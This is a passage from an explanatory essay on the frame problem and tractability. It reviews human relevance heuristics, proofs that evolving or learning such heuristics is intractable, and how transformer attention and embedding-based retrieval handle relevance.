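Van Rooij and colleagues answer that a theory can be an idealization, provided that some tractable algorithm comes close to it. Division passes this test because a calculator can get as many digits right as anyone wants. An NP-hard function fails, they argue, because no tractable algorithm comes close. But the argument then depends on what "close" means, and the lemmas are weakest on that point. If a heuristic reliably achieves 87.8% of the best coherence, or errs once in $10^{100}$ tries, a psychologist could reasonably treat the intractable function as an idealization of what people do. The argument is strongest against a theorist who says "people use heuristics" without describing the heuristic or how its answers relate to the function in the theory.

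Most of this doesn't concern engineers. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) extends the thesis from minds to AI, where it has different implications. A psychologist has to describe the function that people actually compute, so one who replaces f with $f_H$ is admitting that the old theory was wrong, whereas an engineer who does the same has only changed the specification. For example, the planners that take a few milliseconds to plan how to carry balls between rooms accept any plan that works. They don't compute the shortest plan, so nobody has to explain how they could.

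The engineer needs to know how often a fast method fails on the inputs it will meet, and how much damage the failures do. A consistent theory does not make a relevance heuristic any better if the heuristic discards a rocket the plan needed. None of the three lemmas gives a failure rate, so judging a particular heuristic requires looking at what it ignores and where people or machines use it.

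## Heuristics proposed for human minds and where they come from

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways in which people might find what is relevant without going through everything they know. Each proposal makes the task tractable by giving up part of it. Fodor objected that the proposals assume what they are supposed to explain. Following a rule, the woman with the hospital appointment might check the tram timetable and then stop thinking, but something must first have picked out the timetable as the thing to check, and that choice is the relevance problem again. Some of the proposals answer this objection better than others.

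### Stopping at the first decisive cue

The psychologist Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that the mind contains an "adaptive toolbox" of fast and frugal heuristics. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes each heuristic as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. One of the simplest is the recognition heuristic: pick whichever of two options you recognize. It works quite well for guessing who will win a tennis match, because good players tend to be famous.

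Many of these heuristics can take the form of a fast-and-frugal tree, which is a list of cues in a fixed order, each with an action attached. For the trip to the hospital, the tree might be:

1. If there is a match today, leave an hour early.
2. If the number 14 isn't running, take the bus.
3. Otherwise, take the tram at the usual time.

The woman acts on the first line that applies and ignores the rest. She doesn't need to think about the price of copper, because the second line covers its effect on the trams. But if there is a match on a day when the 14 isn't running, she stops at the first line and leaves an hour early to wait for a tram that won't come.

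The tree drops the requirement to weigh all the relevant evidence, and this can work very well. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of catching a ball. People and dogs do it by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, so they don't have to calculate the ball's path.

Fodor objected that someone with many heuristics has to decide which one to use, and before that how to decide, and so on forever. Chow (2013) replies in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* that a few features of the situation could trigger a heuristic directly, or the heuristic could be built into the mind, so no decision is needed. This stops the regress, but the wrong heuristic will sometimes be used, and the lemma on finite sets of heuristics implies that no fast method of choosing could avoid this for an intractable problem.

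Another objection, from Chow, is that Gigerenzer's heuristics mostly help people choose between two things they know little about. Much of human thought isn't like that. The woman, for example, knows too much about her city to go through it all. Trees can handle more than two options, as the one above does, but the impressive results come from tasks that researchers chose, with cues they had already found useful, so they don't explain how matches and trams got onto the woman's list.

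### Modules that see only their own data

A module is a specialized mental system that can use only a small amount of information. The visual system seems to contain some modules. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. That person's belief that the lines are equal is relevant, but their visual system has no access to it.

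Fodor accepted modules for perception and language but denied that general reasoning could consist of them. Defenders of "massive modularity", such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think it does. On their view, relevance is easy to determine because each module has little information to search. The strict version of this view gives up Fodor's claim that any belief may bear on any problem, so a module for transport, for example, could never use information about the price of copper.

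But people do make such connections, and Carruthers allows for them with what he calls wide encapsulation, in which any information might reach a module but most of it won't on a given occasion. The philosopher Richard Samuels objects, it seems rightly, that this amounts to denying that the mind searches everything, which hardly anyone thinks it does. Samuels thinks tractable reasoning needs no modules, only some technique that limits how much the mind looks at and usually picks out a good part of what is relevant. He compares such a technique to a web search engine, but Chow points out that fast retrieval doesn't determine whether the results are relevant.

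For modules, the smuggling objection concerns routing. Something has to send each problem to the right module, and if it must understand the problem first, it is the kind of general reasoner that modules were meant to replace. Clark Barrett has a good reply, which is that modules might work like enzymes. An enzyme acts on any molecule that fits it, and nothing has to direct the molecules to the right enzyme. Similarly, a module could have access to a common pool of information and respond to whatever has the right form. This removes the need for a router, but it doesn't explain how modules for commodity prices, crime and transport come to work together on a single trip.

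### Following the cheapest path

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson start by redefining "relevant" in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996). On their definition, information is more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose someone holds a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to her than "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells her more. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that she could work out only by checking whether 49 is the square root of 2207, because it takes less effort to process.

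Nobody can compare all combinations of new information and old beliefs to find the most relevant one, so Sperber and Wilson propose a shortcut:

1. Attend to whatever is easiest to notice.
2. Interpret it using whatever comes to mind first.
3. Continue while the results are improving, and give up when they tail off and some other line of thought promises more.

The third step is their answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A person always has several thoughts competing for her attention, and the less productive ones lose. She only needs to sense whether effect and effort are rising or falling, not calculate them.

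Sperber and Wilson give up the demand to use all the relevant evidence one has. Their example is cooking for Granny. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso buco, so you make that. You probably also know that she once complained about the quality of veal these days, but you don't think of it. They grant that they have not solved the problem as Fodor poses it, and they deny that anyone solves it.

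Critics replied that what comes to mind first is useful only if memory already keeps relevant things together, in which case the organization of memory explains how people find what is relevant. Sperber and Wilson accept that memory must be organized this way. They answer that psychologists have independent evidence that memory is organized in chunks, that evolution and learning would favor useful chunks, and that experiments can test which items activate each other. This reply is respectable because it turns the charge of circularity into a question about memory that researchers can investigate.

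The same idea explains why people don't think about fridgeons. Someone who learns that Fodor's fridge is on could infer, for each particle in the universe, that it is now a fridgeon, but nothing further follows from any of these conclusions. By contrast, someone who learns that some food is in the fridge can infer that it will keep longer and taste different.

The rule's weakness is that following it means judging a line of thought by its immediate returns. Cherniak's man with the match followed the path of least effort exactly. He acted on the first idea that seemed likely to give him the light he needed, and it could have blown him up. Sperber and Wilson accept that their rule would cut off some thoughts with great hidden potential, and say this is why individuals so rarely make scientific discoveries.

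### Specialists working in parallel

Dennett illustrated the frame problem with three robots that have to save an object on a wagon from a room containing a time bomb. The first robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it doesn't realize that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along. The second, built to work out all the consequences of its actions, has just proved that the walls won't change color and is starting on a proof about the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

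*Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) attributes the intractability of deciding what is relevant to a poor design, in which one central process considers possibilities one at a time. It proposes instead that many specialist processes run in parallel and compete for access to a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, and they may then respond to it. On this account, someone sees an elephant in an inkblot because the blot triggers a specialist for elephant shapes that was already running, so no central process has to check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on.

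The proposal drops the central search. Shanahan and Baars also argue that Fodor never showed such a search to be infeasible, since looking up one item among a billion takes only about 30 steps if the items are stored in a suitably ordered tree.

The workspace still has to select a winner. One suggestion is that each specialist could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. That seems to leave the specialists with the whole problem of deciding what is relevant. A specialist in copper prices, for example, would have to detect that it had something to contribute when it received "trip to the hospital".

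The best reply is that no single specialist has to make the whole connection. The hospital trip brings up the tram, the tram brings up the stolen cable, and the cable brings up copper. Each step needs only a short association, and broadcasting links them into a chain. This is plausible and fits the way people's thoughts wander. However, each step also activates specialists with nothing useful to offer, so the ratings still have to be good. Some facts also matter only in combination, and none of them looks relevant on its own. Shanahan and Baars recognize this difficulty but set it aside as a separate question. For them, the frame problem is how people manage to select relevant information from a large mass of beliefs, not how far they can follow the implications of those beliefs.

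Shanahan and Baars look for support in computer models of analogy, where a program has to find a useful comparison in a large memory. One model, ARCS, can take on the order of $n^2m^4$ steps, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest. With a million cases, $n^2$ alone is a trillion, and Shanahan and Baars concede that this model supports them only modestly. Another model, MAC/FAC, first applies a crude, fast filter to everything in memory, which is easy to do in parallel, and then carefully compares the few cases that pass. If the filter misses a deep analogy, the model never examines it carefully.

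### Small causal models

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, make the question more exact. They suppose that a person's causal knowledge forms a huge Bayesian network, P, which is too expensive to use as a whole. She uses a smaller network instead, leaving out some of the variables. The best small network is the one that minimizes

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*) + c(P^*),$$

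where P\* is the small network, the first term measures in bits how far its answer to her question is from the answer of the full network, and c is the cost of using it.

One of their examples is predicting air pressure from past weather, where every earlier day could in principle matter. They set a penalty of 0.02 bits for each day included and varied how strongly one day's pressure depends on the day before. The best network never included more than three days. The size of the penalty was arbitrary, but any penalty above zero makes the best network finite, even though the full network is infinite.

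In another example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and the question is whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. In the most extreme version, the full network puts the probability that she has the bicycle at 67%. A smaller network that leaves out the possibility of lost gloves puts it at 95%, which is badly wrong. Yet Icard and Goodman find that the smaller network can lead to better guesses. People who guess by imagining a single case drawn from their network are right 56% of the time with the full network and 66% with the smaller one, because "yes" is the better guess and the smaller network leads them to say it more often. People who always chose the more probable answer would be right 67% of the time with either network, so the advantage comes from the smaller network's error partly canceling the error of guessing from a single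 case.

Leaving out the lost gloves reduced the chance of a correct guess by only about 2.4 percentage points, averaged over more than seven million settings of the probabilities. That is a small loss in accuracy for a simpler network, although an average over all possible settings may poorly represent the ones people meet.

The theory also predicts when people should ignore alternative causes. Suppose that thieves take the tram cable on 10% of days, that this makes the woman late 80% of the time, and that all other causes together make her late 30% of the time. If her sister hears of a theft, the correct probability that the woman will be late is 86%. Ignoring the other causes gives 80%, which is close enough. But if the sister knows only that the woman is late, the correct probability that thieves took the cable is 24%, and ignoring the other causes gives 100%. Philip Fernbach and colleagues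 found that people do tend to ignore other causes when they predict an effect and to consider them when they diagnose a cause.

This looks like good evidence that people ignore variables when doing so adds little error, but the strength of the evidence depends on how people use their networks. If they calculate nearly exact probabilities, ignoring other causes adds about twice as much error in diagnosis as in prediction, as the theory requires. If they imagine a single case, as in the glove example, it adds more than four times as much error in prediction as in diagnosis. Icard and Goodman therefore conclude that, if their explanation is right, people in these experiments were not relying on a single imagined case.

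The smuggling objection applies especially clearly here, because finding the best small network by this formula requires comparing the candidates with the full network, which takes more work than using the full network once. Icard and Goodman admit that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and does not explain how the mind makes the selection, but they offer two hints. People may follow a general policy for each type of question, such as ignoring other causes in predictions, which would explain why they do so even when it leads to very bad answers. People also seem to add a variable when they run into an apparent contradiction. Starting small and expanding only when something goes wrong would avoid comparing networks, although the person would still have to notice the problem and find the missing variable.

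### Do people solve the frame problem at all?

Chow separates the frame problem into six versions and argues that heuristics solve only some of them. One version is the computational problem of limiting how much a mind considers. A mind could easily solve this badly, for instance by considering only the top three items on a grocery list, whatever the question. Another is the epistemological problem of how a mind manages to consider mostly the right things.

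Chow thinks that people don't solve the epistemological problem or even try to. Science comes closest to trying, and it takes teams of people many years and still gets things wrong. If so, there is no miraculous ability for a theory of mind to explain, and Fodor's worry disappears. On Chow's view, people do solve the problem of organizing stored knowledge so that the useful parts are easy to reach. Chow compares this to looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a large bookcase. Several simple methods will find it quickly if the books are in order, but no method will do well, except by luck, if they are in random order.

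The point about storage is a good one, but the argument that people don't solve the epistemological problem holds them to a stricter standard than Chow's own definition. He defines the problem as considering mostly only what is relevant, but says people fail at it because they can't be sure they have missed nothing. The woman's five facts may all be relevant even if she has overlooked a sixth. Chow himself says that what people consider must often turn out to be relevant, given how well they get on in the world. By his definition, then, people solve much of the problem, and how they do it still needs explaining.

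Chow's explanation is that memory reflects the world, so things connected in the world are connected in memory. His account of the mind is therefore much like Sperber and Wilson's, and like Cherniak's account of files. A librarian puts the books in a bookcase in order, but nobody arranged the woman's memory, so evolution, learning or both must have organized it.

### Leaving the work to evolution

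Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this answer only moves the intractability from cognition to evolution. They consider the adaptive toolbox, massive modularity and resource rationality. Resource rationality, which includes Icard and Goodman's proposal, is the view that people make the best use of limited computing power. All three views hold that thinking is tractable because evolution gave the mind the right design. Rich and colleagues ask how hard it is to find that design.

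The evolution of a mind can be modeled as a search problem. Given a set of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of permitted minds, evolution has to find a mind in that class whose average score reaches some minimum. A toolbox mind may use only a few of the available pieces of information. In a modular mind, this limit applies to each module, and there can be at most a third as many modules as situations, since otherwise the modules could be a table of answers. Resource-rational minds differ in the resources they need to run, which must stay below a limit. Finding a good enough mind is NP-hard in all three cases.

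The exception is the classical rational mind, which considers every action in every possible situation and picks the best. This takes far too long to run, but the program is short and the same for every environment, so it is easy to find. Of the minds considered, only this intractable one is therefore tractable to evolve. That does little to support the classical mind, which would still decide too slowly to act in time, and Rich and colleagues acknowledge that its evolution could have been impossible for other reasons. But the result does show that these theories can't claim an advantage in tractability merely by leaving the hard part to evolution.

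For the toolbox, this builds on an earlier proof. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argued that the toolbox theory hides its intractability in the process of adaptation. They measured how well a toolbox fits an environment by

$$er = \frac{\text{situations in which it selects a satisfactory action}}{\text{all situations}}$$

and proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given minimum is NP-hard.

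The proof uses the dominating set problem, in which every tram junction must have a guard or be next to a junction that has one. The construction can use one situation per junction, in which an alarm goes off there and the right action is to respond. The creature has one possible cue per junction, which is present when the alarm is at that junction or next to it. One more situation has no alarm and no cues, and the right action is to do nothing. A single tree with at most ten cues can then be right in every situation exactly when ten guards are enough to cover the network, with the guards placed at the junctions that match the tree's cues.

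In their 2019 paper, Rich and colleagues prove that it doesn't help if evolution only has to deal with environments for which a good toolbox exists. Checking whether a given toolbox is good enough is quick, so a fast method that worked whenever a good toolbox existed would also solve the original problem. It could be run on any environment, and failure to produce a good toolbox in the expected time would show that none exists.

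Adapting a toolbox is also intractable when the creature starts with one that suits its present environment and only one event, situation or action changes at a time. Even a change that small can require rebuilding the whole toolbox. If each small adjustment were always easy, one could start with a trivial environment and build any other in small steps, adjusting the toolbox at each step. The total work would still be tractable, so this would also solve the original problem.

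### Is a workable toolbox enough?

According to Rich and colleagues, their intractability result applies even if evolution needed only a toolbox that worked, not the best one. The result holds for any minimum success rate above zero, so evolving a toolbox that is right just 10% of the time is also intractable in general.

This answer is less decisive than it sounds. One can lower the minimum in the guard example to 10% by adding nine situations with no satisfactory action for each original one. A tree must then get every original situation right to reach 10%, so the low figure isn't lenient. In an easier environment, with two possible actions of which exactly one is right each time, a creature can reach 50% without any cues by always taking the action that is right more often.

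Still, "workable" usually means right more than half the time, and a stronger result than the pessimists' own supports their case here. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved in 2009 that it can be NP-hard to do even slightly better than half. Even if some simple rule is right in 99% of situations, no tractable method is guaranteed to find a single tree that is right in 51%, unless P = NP.

The problem becomes easy, however, if some tree is right in *every* situation and its length doesn't matter. A simple procedure can then build such a tree by finding a cue for which a single action works in all the situations that contain it, putting that cue first, removing those situations, and repeating. This never gets stuck, because a tree that is right in all the situations is also right in any that remain. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring a short tree or from an environment where every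 tree is wrong in some situations. Real creatures probably face both, but the easy case shows that the structure of the environment can make adaptation tractable.

The time available to evolution doesn't resolve the problem either. Even if $10^{40}$ organisms had each tried a different design, they would have covered all combinations of only about 133 yes-or-no features. Natural selection isn't a blind search, since it keeps what works, but the proofs apply to every polynomial-time method. Rich and colleagues add that random mutation doesn't help if, as is widely assumed, randomness can't make intractable problems tractable.

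In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate the difficulty directly. With 10 events and 50 actions, a small toolbox with room for 12 cues and 9 actions can take about $2 \times 10^{27}$ forms. They calculated that about two in a billion would be right at least half the time, so a population of 500 with a new generation every 15 years would need some 16 million years to produce one. But this estimate leaves out natural selection, because it assumes every generation starts again at random.

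Their simulations do include selection. In the first set of 20, the average toolbox was right in only 2.8% of situations, and every population died out well before a thousand generations, often before a hundred. Selection therefore had little time to work, which makes the simulations much weaker evidence than the proofs. Under other settings, some populations survived with toolboxes that were still right less than half the time, which partly supports the reply that a modest toolbox is enough.

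Evolution may not have had to find each heuristic separately. *More Thumbs Than Rules* asks whether heuristics are exaptations, traits that evolved for one purpose and later came to serve another. Reuse would reduce the search, but something would still have to match old heuristics to new tasks.

The best objection to the proofs is that evolution doesn't have to succeed in every possible environment. Our ancestors lived in a tiny fraction of them, and perhaps those were easy. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility, but they want defenders of the toolbox to say which features made those environments easy, rather than just say that our ancestors got lucky. If a coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, it is more reasonable to look for something odd about the coin than to attribute the result to chance. Human environments have also kept changing, so the luck would have had to continue.

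That demand is reasonable, but nobody seems to have met it for the toolbox as a whole. If forced to bet, Rich and colleagues would say that evolution did not make all thinking tractable in advance. They think it more likely that evolution did part of the adapting, that people configure their own strategies as they go along, and that the world is "friendly" enough for both to succeed. All of this applies whether genes, culture or individual learning do the adapting, so the same question arises about training AI systems.

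## Whether machine learning can supply a general sense of relevance

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Nobody gives it rules for which facts are relevant to which questions, so if it judges relevance well, it must have learned to do so from data.

### How a language model weighs what it has read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. To predict the next token, it has to combine information from the tokens before it. Most models do this with attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, a network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017.

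For the current position in the text, the network computes a list of d numbers called the query, q. For each token i that it has read, it computes a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$. Multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products gives $q \cdot k_i$, which measures how well they match. Token i then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

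The weights add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values. A large model often does this thousands of times per token, with different queries, keys and values each time.

Suppose the text is "Thieves took the cable, the cat is asleep, so the tram is". The table gives invented scores (the exponents in the formula) for four of the words. The last column adds 10,000 irrelevant words, each with a score of 0.

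| Word | Score | Weight among the four words | Weight with 10,000 irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| thieves | 2 | 12% | 0.07% |
| cable | 4 | 85% | 0.54% |
| cat | 0 | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| asleep | 0 | 1.6% | 0.01% |

Each irrelevant word gets almost no weight, but together they get more than 99% of the total. The score for "cable" would have to rise from 4 to 12 for its weight to reach 94%. A model can therefore ignore a lot of irrelevant text, but only if training has made it score relevant words much higher than irrelevant ones.

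Attention sets no advance limit on which tokens may matter, so within the text it is isotropic in Fodor's sense. It also takes little computation. With 100,000 tokens to look back on, each query takes 100,000 small calculations. The amount of computation per step depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. To use more computation on a hard question, a model has to take more steps, for example by writing out its reasoning, which then becomes part of the text it can attend to. It can also run a search and add the results to the text.

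An attention weight is an imperfect measure of relevance, because a token can have a large weight and still make no difference to the prediction, much as a variable can occur in a formula without affecting its value.

Training gradually adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. A connection between cable theft and late trams gets stronger if it helps to predict what people write. The result is close to Kwisthout's "expected relevancy", a measure of how much one thing can be expected to matter to another. This partly answers the objection that heuristics rely on relevance judgments their designers have already made, because no designer had to specify these connections.

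Such a model may learn rare connections even though ignoring any one of them barely changes the average error that training reduces. A fact that matters to only one prediction in a million still matters to a million predictions in a trillion tokens of text. Events that are rare in one person's life may also be common in the training data, because newspapers report accidents and leave out uneventful trips. The traveler who would have needed about 300,000 trips to have a good chance of experiencing one serious accident can read about accidents instead.

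### What language leaves out

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, attributes much of AI systems' general reasoning ability to the text they are trained on. He observes that only systems trained on large amounts of natural language reason well across many domains, such as number, location and other people's goals. Networks trained on images or board games can excel in their own domain but don't combine information from many domains in this way. He denies that this is just because engineers built them for narrow purposes.

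His explanation is that language is compressed enough to make general inference tractable. A 30-second video of very bad video-call quality takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The video records every flicker of light on the wallpaper, while the novel mostly records things people care about. Prediction gets harder as the number of possible continuations grows. Rothschild wrote in mid-2025 that networks with enormous computing power still struggled to continue a video sensibly, although the same power had produced models that could continue almost any text.

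To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o what happens to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the table would tilt and that gravity, which the question hadn't mentioned, would move the roll toward the lower side.

The amount of compression can't be the whole explanation, since three megabytes of random digits would be just as compact but no help. The important thing is which details language keeps. English has words for trams, thieves and copper, but it had no word for a fridgeon until Fodor invented one to pose a problem. English speakers have left out such properties for centuries, and writers leave out more with every sentence. Anyone who mentions the stolen cable in a story about a late tram has already judged that the cable matters.

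If this is right, language models inherit many relevance judgments from the people who wrote their training data. That can be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't explain how people came to make those judgments. Rothschild leaves open how much language shapes human thought and how much thought shaped language.

"Tractable" also has a looser meaning here than in complexity theory. Kwisthout's formula "ψ AND x" can be written in plain English as a few hundred short sentences about which guests will come to a party depending on who else comes. This text would be much shorter than *War and Peace*, but deciding whether x matters would be exactly as hard as before. Language helps because people seldom write such texts and mostly ask about things for which earlier writers have already worked out what is relevant.

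### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

Van Rooij, who defended the tractable cognition thesis, doubts that any amount of human data would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), she, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that building a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behavior is computationally intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to do this under ideal conditions. The examples contain no errors, the engineer can draw more of them at will, and any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a human might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors, $B_s$ the human-like ones in situation s, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which the examples come. Given $\mathcal{D}$ and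 a size limit K, the engineer has to find a program A no larger than K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of picking a behavior at random. The other two quantities, δ(n) and ε(n), may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, suppose each situation has two possible behaviors, one of them human-like, and both quantities are $1/n^2$. With n = 100, the program needs to be human-like in only 50.01% of situations, and the method needs to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

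This looks absurdly easy. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless argue that no polynomial-time method can do it, and they call this the Ingenia theorem. Their proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program no larger than k predicts y from x every time.
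- No program of that size predicts y with a probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. If n is 1,000 and c is one half, the programs in the second case are right at most 50.00000003% of the time, which is far from perfect prediction. Yet a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that no tractable method can tell the two cases apart, under the usual assumptions about NP. A perfect rule can therefore exist and still be infeasible to find from examples, just as the pattern in well-encrypted text is infeasible to find without the key.

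Now suppose the engineer had a fast learning method that solved the original problem. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behavior in it, and run the method with K = k.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program is clearly right more than half the time, and "chance" otherwise.

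If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Suppose one run in ten finds a program that is right 52% of the time. Then 30 runs will find at least one such program with about 95% probability, and testing each program on some 35,000 fresh examples is enough to tell 52% from 50%. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one that does. Running the method and testing its programs would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, no such learning method exists.

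Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems that anyone could build in the next few decades "decoys", which may look human-like but are "wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply this to single capacities, such as reasoning and problem-solving, as well as to whole minds. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest say that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. If they are right, machine learning could not produce a sense of relevance as good as a person's.

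### The objection about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning partway through van Rooij and colleagues' argument. They introduce it as the distribution of human behavior, but in their proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behavior very well might learn nothing from the strange data that the reduction gives it, in which case the reduction fails.

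The proof establishes that no tractable method can learn from *every* such distribution. Guerzhoy notes that a similar result has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning.

He illustrates the problem with the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labeled photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same argument would "prove" that no machine can learn a trivial task, such as telling whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

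This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, even though each condition in that formula might involve only two statements, which would make it easy.

One could defend the theorem by arguing that human behavior is nearly arbitrary, because people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. The ones they use may all be close to algorithms already written down, and the intermediate steps on the paper could make them much easier to learn. Some behavior is unlearnable. If a woman encrypts her letters with a one-time pad, a secret list of random characters used only once, no person or machine can predict the encrypted text without the pad. Since people can't do this either, failing at it doesn't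 make a machine less human-like.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because real engineers have messier data. Messier data does make the real task harder, but Dr. Ingenia's method has to work for any distribution, a requirement real engineers don't face. Nobody has proved that the real task is at least as hard overall.

According to Guerzhoy, a correct proof would need to define human-like behavior mathematically and deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. This bias matters in the earlier example of the woman who is late exactly when an odd number of ten conditions hold, out of 1,000 that might be relevant. No single condition is correlated with lateness, but a method that assumes the rule has the form "an odd number of these" can treat each day as an equation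 and identify all ten conditions, usually after about 1,010 days. Even with that assumption, if her records are wrong one day in ten, the equations contradict each other, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding such rules.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing his objection, and nobody seems to have published an answer to it elsewhere.

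Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, goes further and questions whether skeptics may assume that P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This does not follow, for the same reason he gave against the theorem, which is that a problem can be intractable in general even if the one case that arose on Earth was easy.

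### What survives of the theorem

No tractable training method is guaranteed to learn what is relevant in every possible world where a fast and perfect rule for relevance exists. A learned sense of relevance therefore depends on a good match between the training method and the world. The success of language models is evidence that the match is good for much of what people write about, but it is little evidence about situations unlike any in the training data.

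A trained model that always answers within a polynomial number of steps is a polynomial-time algorithm, however its parameters were set. If P ≠ NP, such a model must therefore misjudge relevance in Kwisthout's sense for infinitely many formulas.

Developers could try to get around this by training a bigger model for longer inputs, so that no single program has to handle every length. Training might then store information that helps with each length. Ruling this out takes a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists also accept. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if this stronger assumption were false, the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse into $\Sigma_2^p$, the class discussed earlier in connection with relevance to explanations.

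Under the usual assumptions, language models do not solve the general problem of relevance. They may still choose relevant facts well on ordinary inputs, and they may or may not do so when the outcome depends on a fact that is rarely relevant. Experiments are needed to test both.

### Searching what the model hasn't read

Much of what might be relevant to a question is not in the model's input, so a retrieval system has to fetch it. The usual method is to convert every document in advance into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents its meaning, and store it. The system then converts the question into a list of the same length, multiplies it entry by entry with each document's list, adds up the products, and returns the k documents with the highest totals. This is fast, but it fixes how a document can relate to questions before anyone has asked one.

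Orion Weller and colleagues proved in 2025 that the length of the lists of numbers representing documents and questions limits which combinations of documents a search can return. For example, if each list has two numbers, every document is a point on a map, every question is a direction, and the search returns the documents farthest in that direction. If four documents lie at the corners of a square, the scores of two opposite corners add up to the same total as the scores of the other two. No question can therefore rank both documents in one opposite pair above both in the other, so the search can't return exactly the two documents at opposite corners.

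Moving the documents around doesn't solve this. By Radon's theorem (1921), any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates, so no question can rank all of one group above all of the other.

With unlimited precision, though, this matters less than it seems to. Lists of 2k numbers are enough to return every combination of k documents, however many documents there are. For pairs, number the documents and give document t the list $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. To retrieve documents a and b, expand

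$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

and use the coefficients of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and $t^4$ as the question's list. The expression is zero for a and b and negative for every other document, so those two come first. (The constant term is missing from the score, but it would change every score by the same amount.) Four numbers are therefore enough for every pair. The catch is that with 50,000 documents the calculation has to be accurate to about 20 digits, many more than embeddings normally store. A real system also has to work out the lists from what the documents mean.

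The experiments by Weller and colleagues are therefore more worrying than the theorem. They wrote 50,000 short documents about what various people like, and 1,000 questions asking who likes a given thing, each with exactly two correct documents. The best embedding models of the time found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. An older search method that matches words did far better. In a small version with 46 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all of them at once, answered every question correctly.

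That last result suggests that the weak point is the use of embeddings as a shortcut. A model that reads the documents together with the question can work out how they are related, but one that relies on embeddings may never retrieve the article about copper prices, because nothing in the article's embedding connects it with a trip to a clinic. Cherniak's man with the match had a similar problem, since he knew that flames ignite gasoline but had stored that fact in the wrong place.

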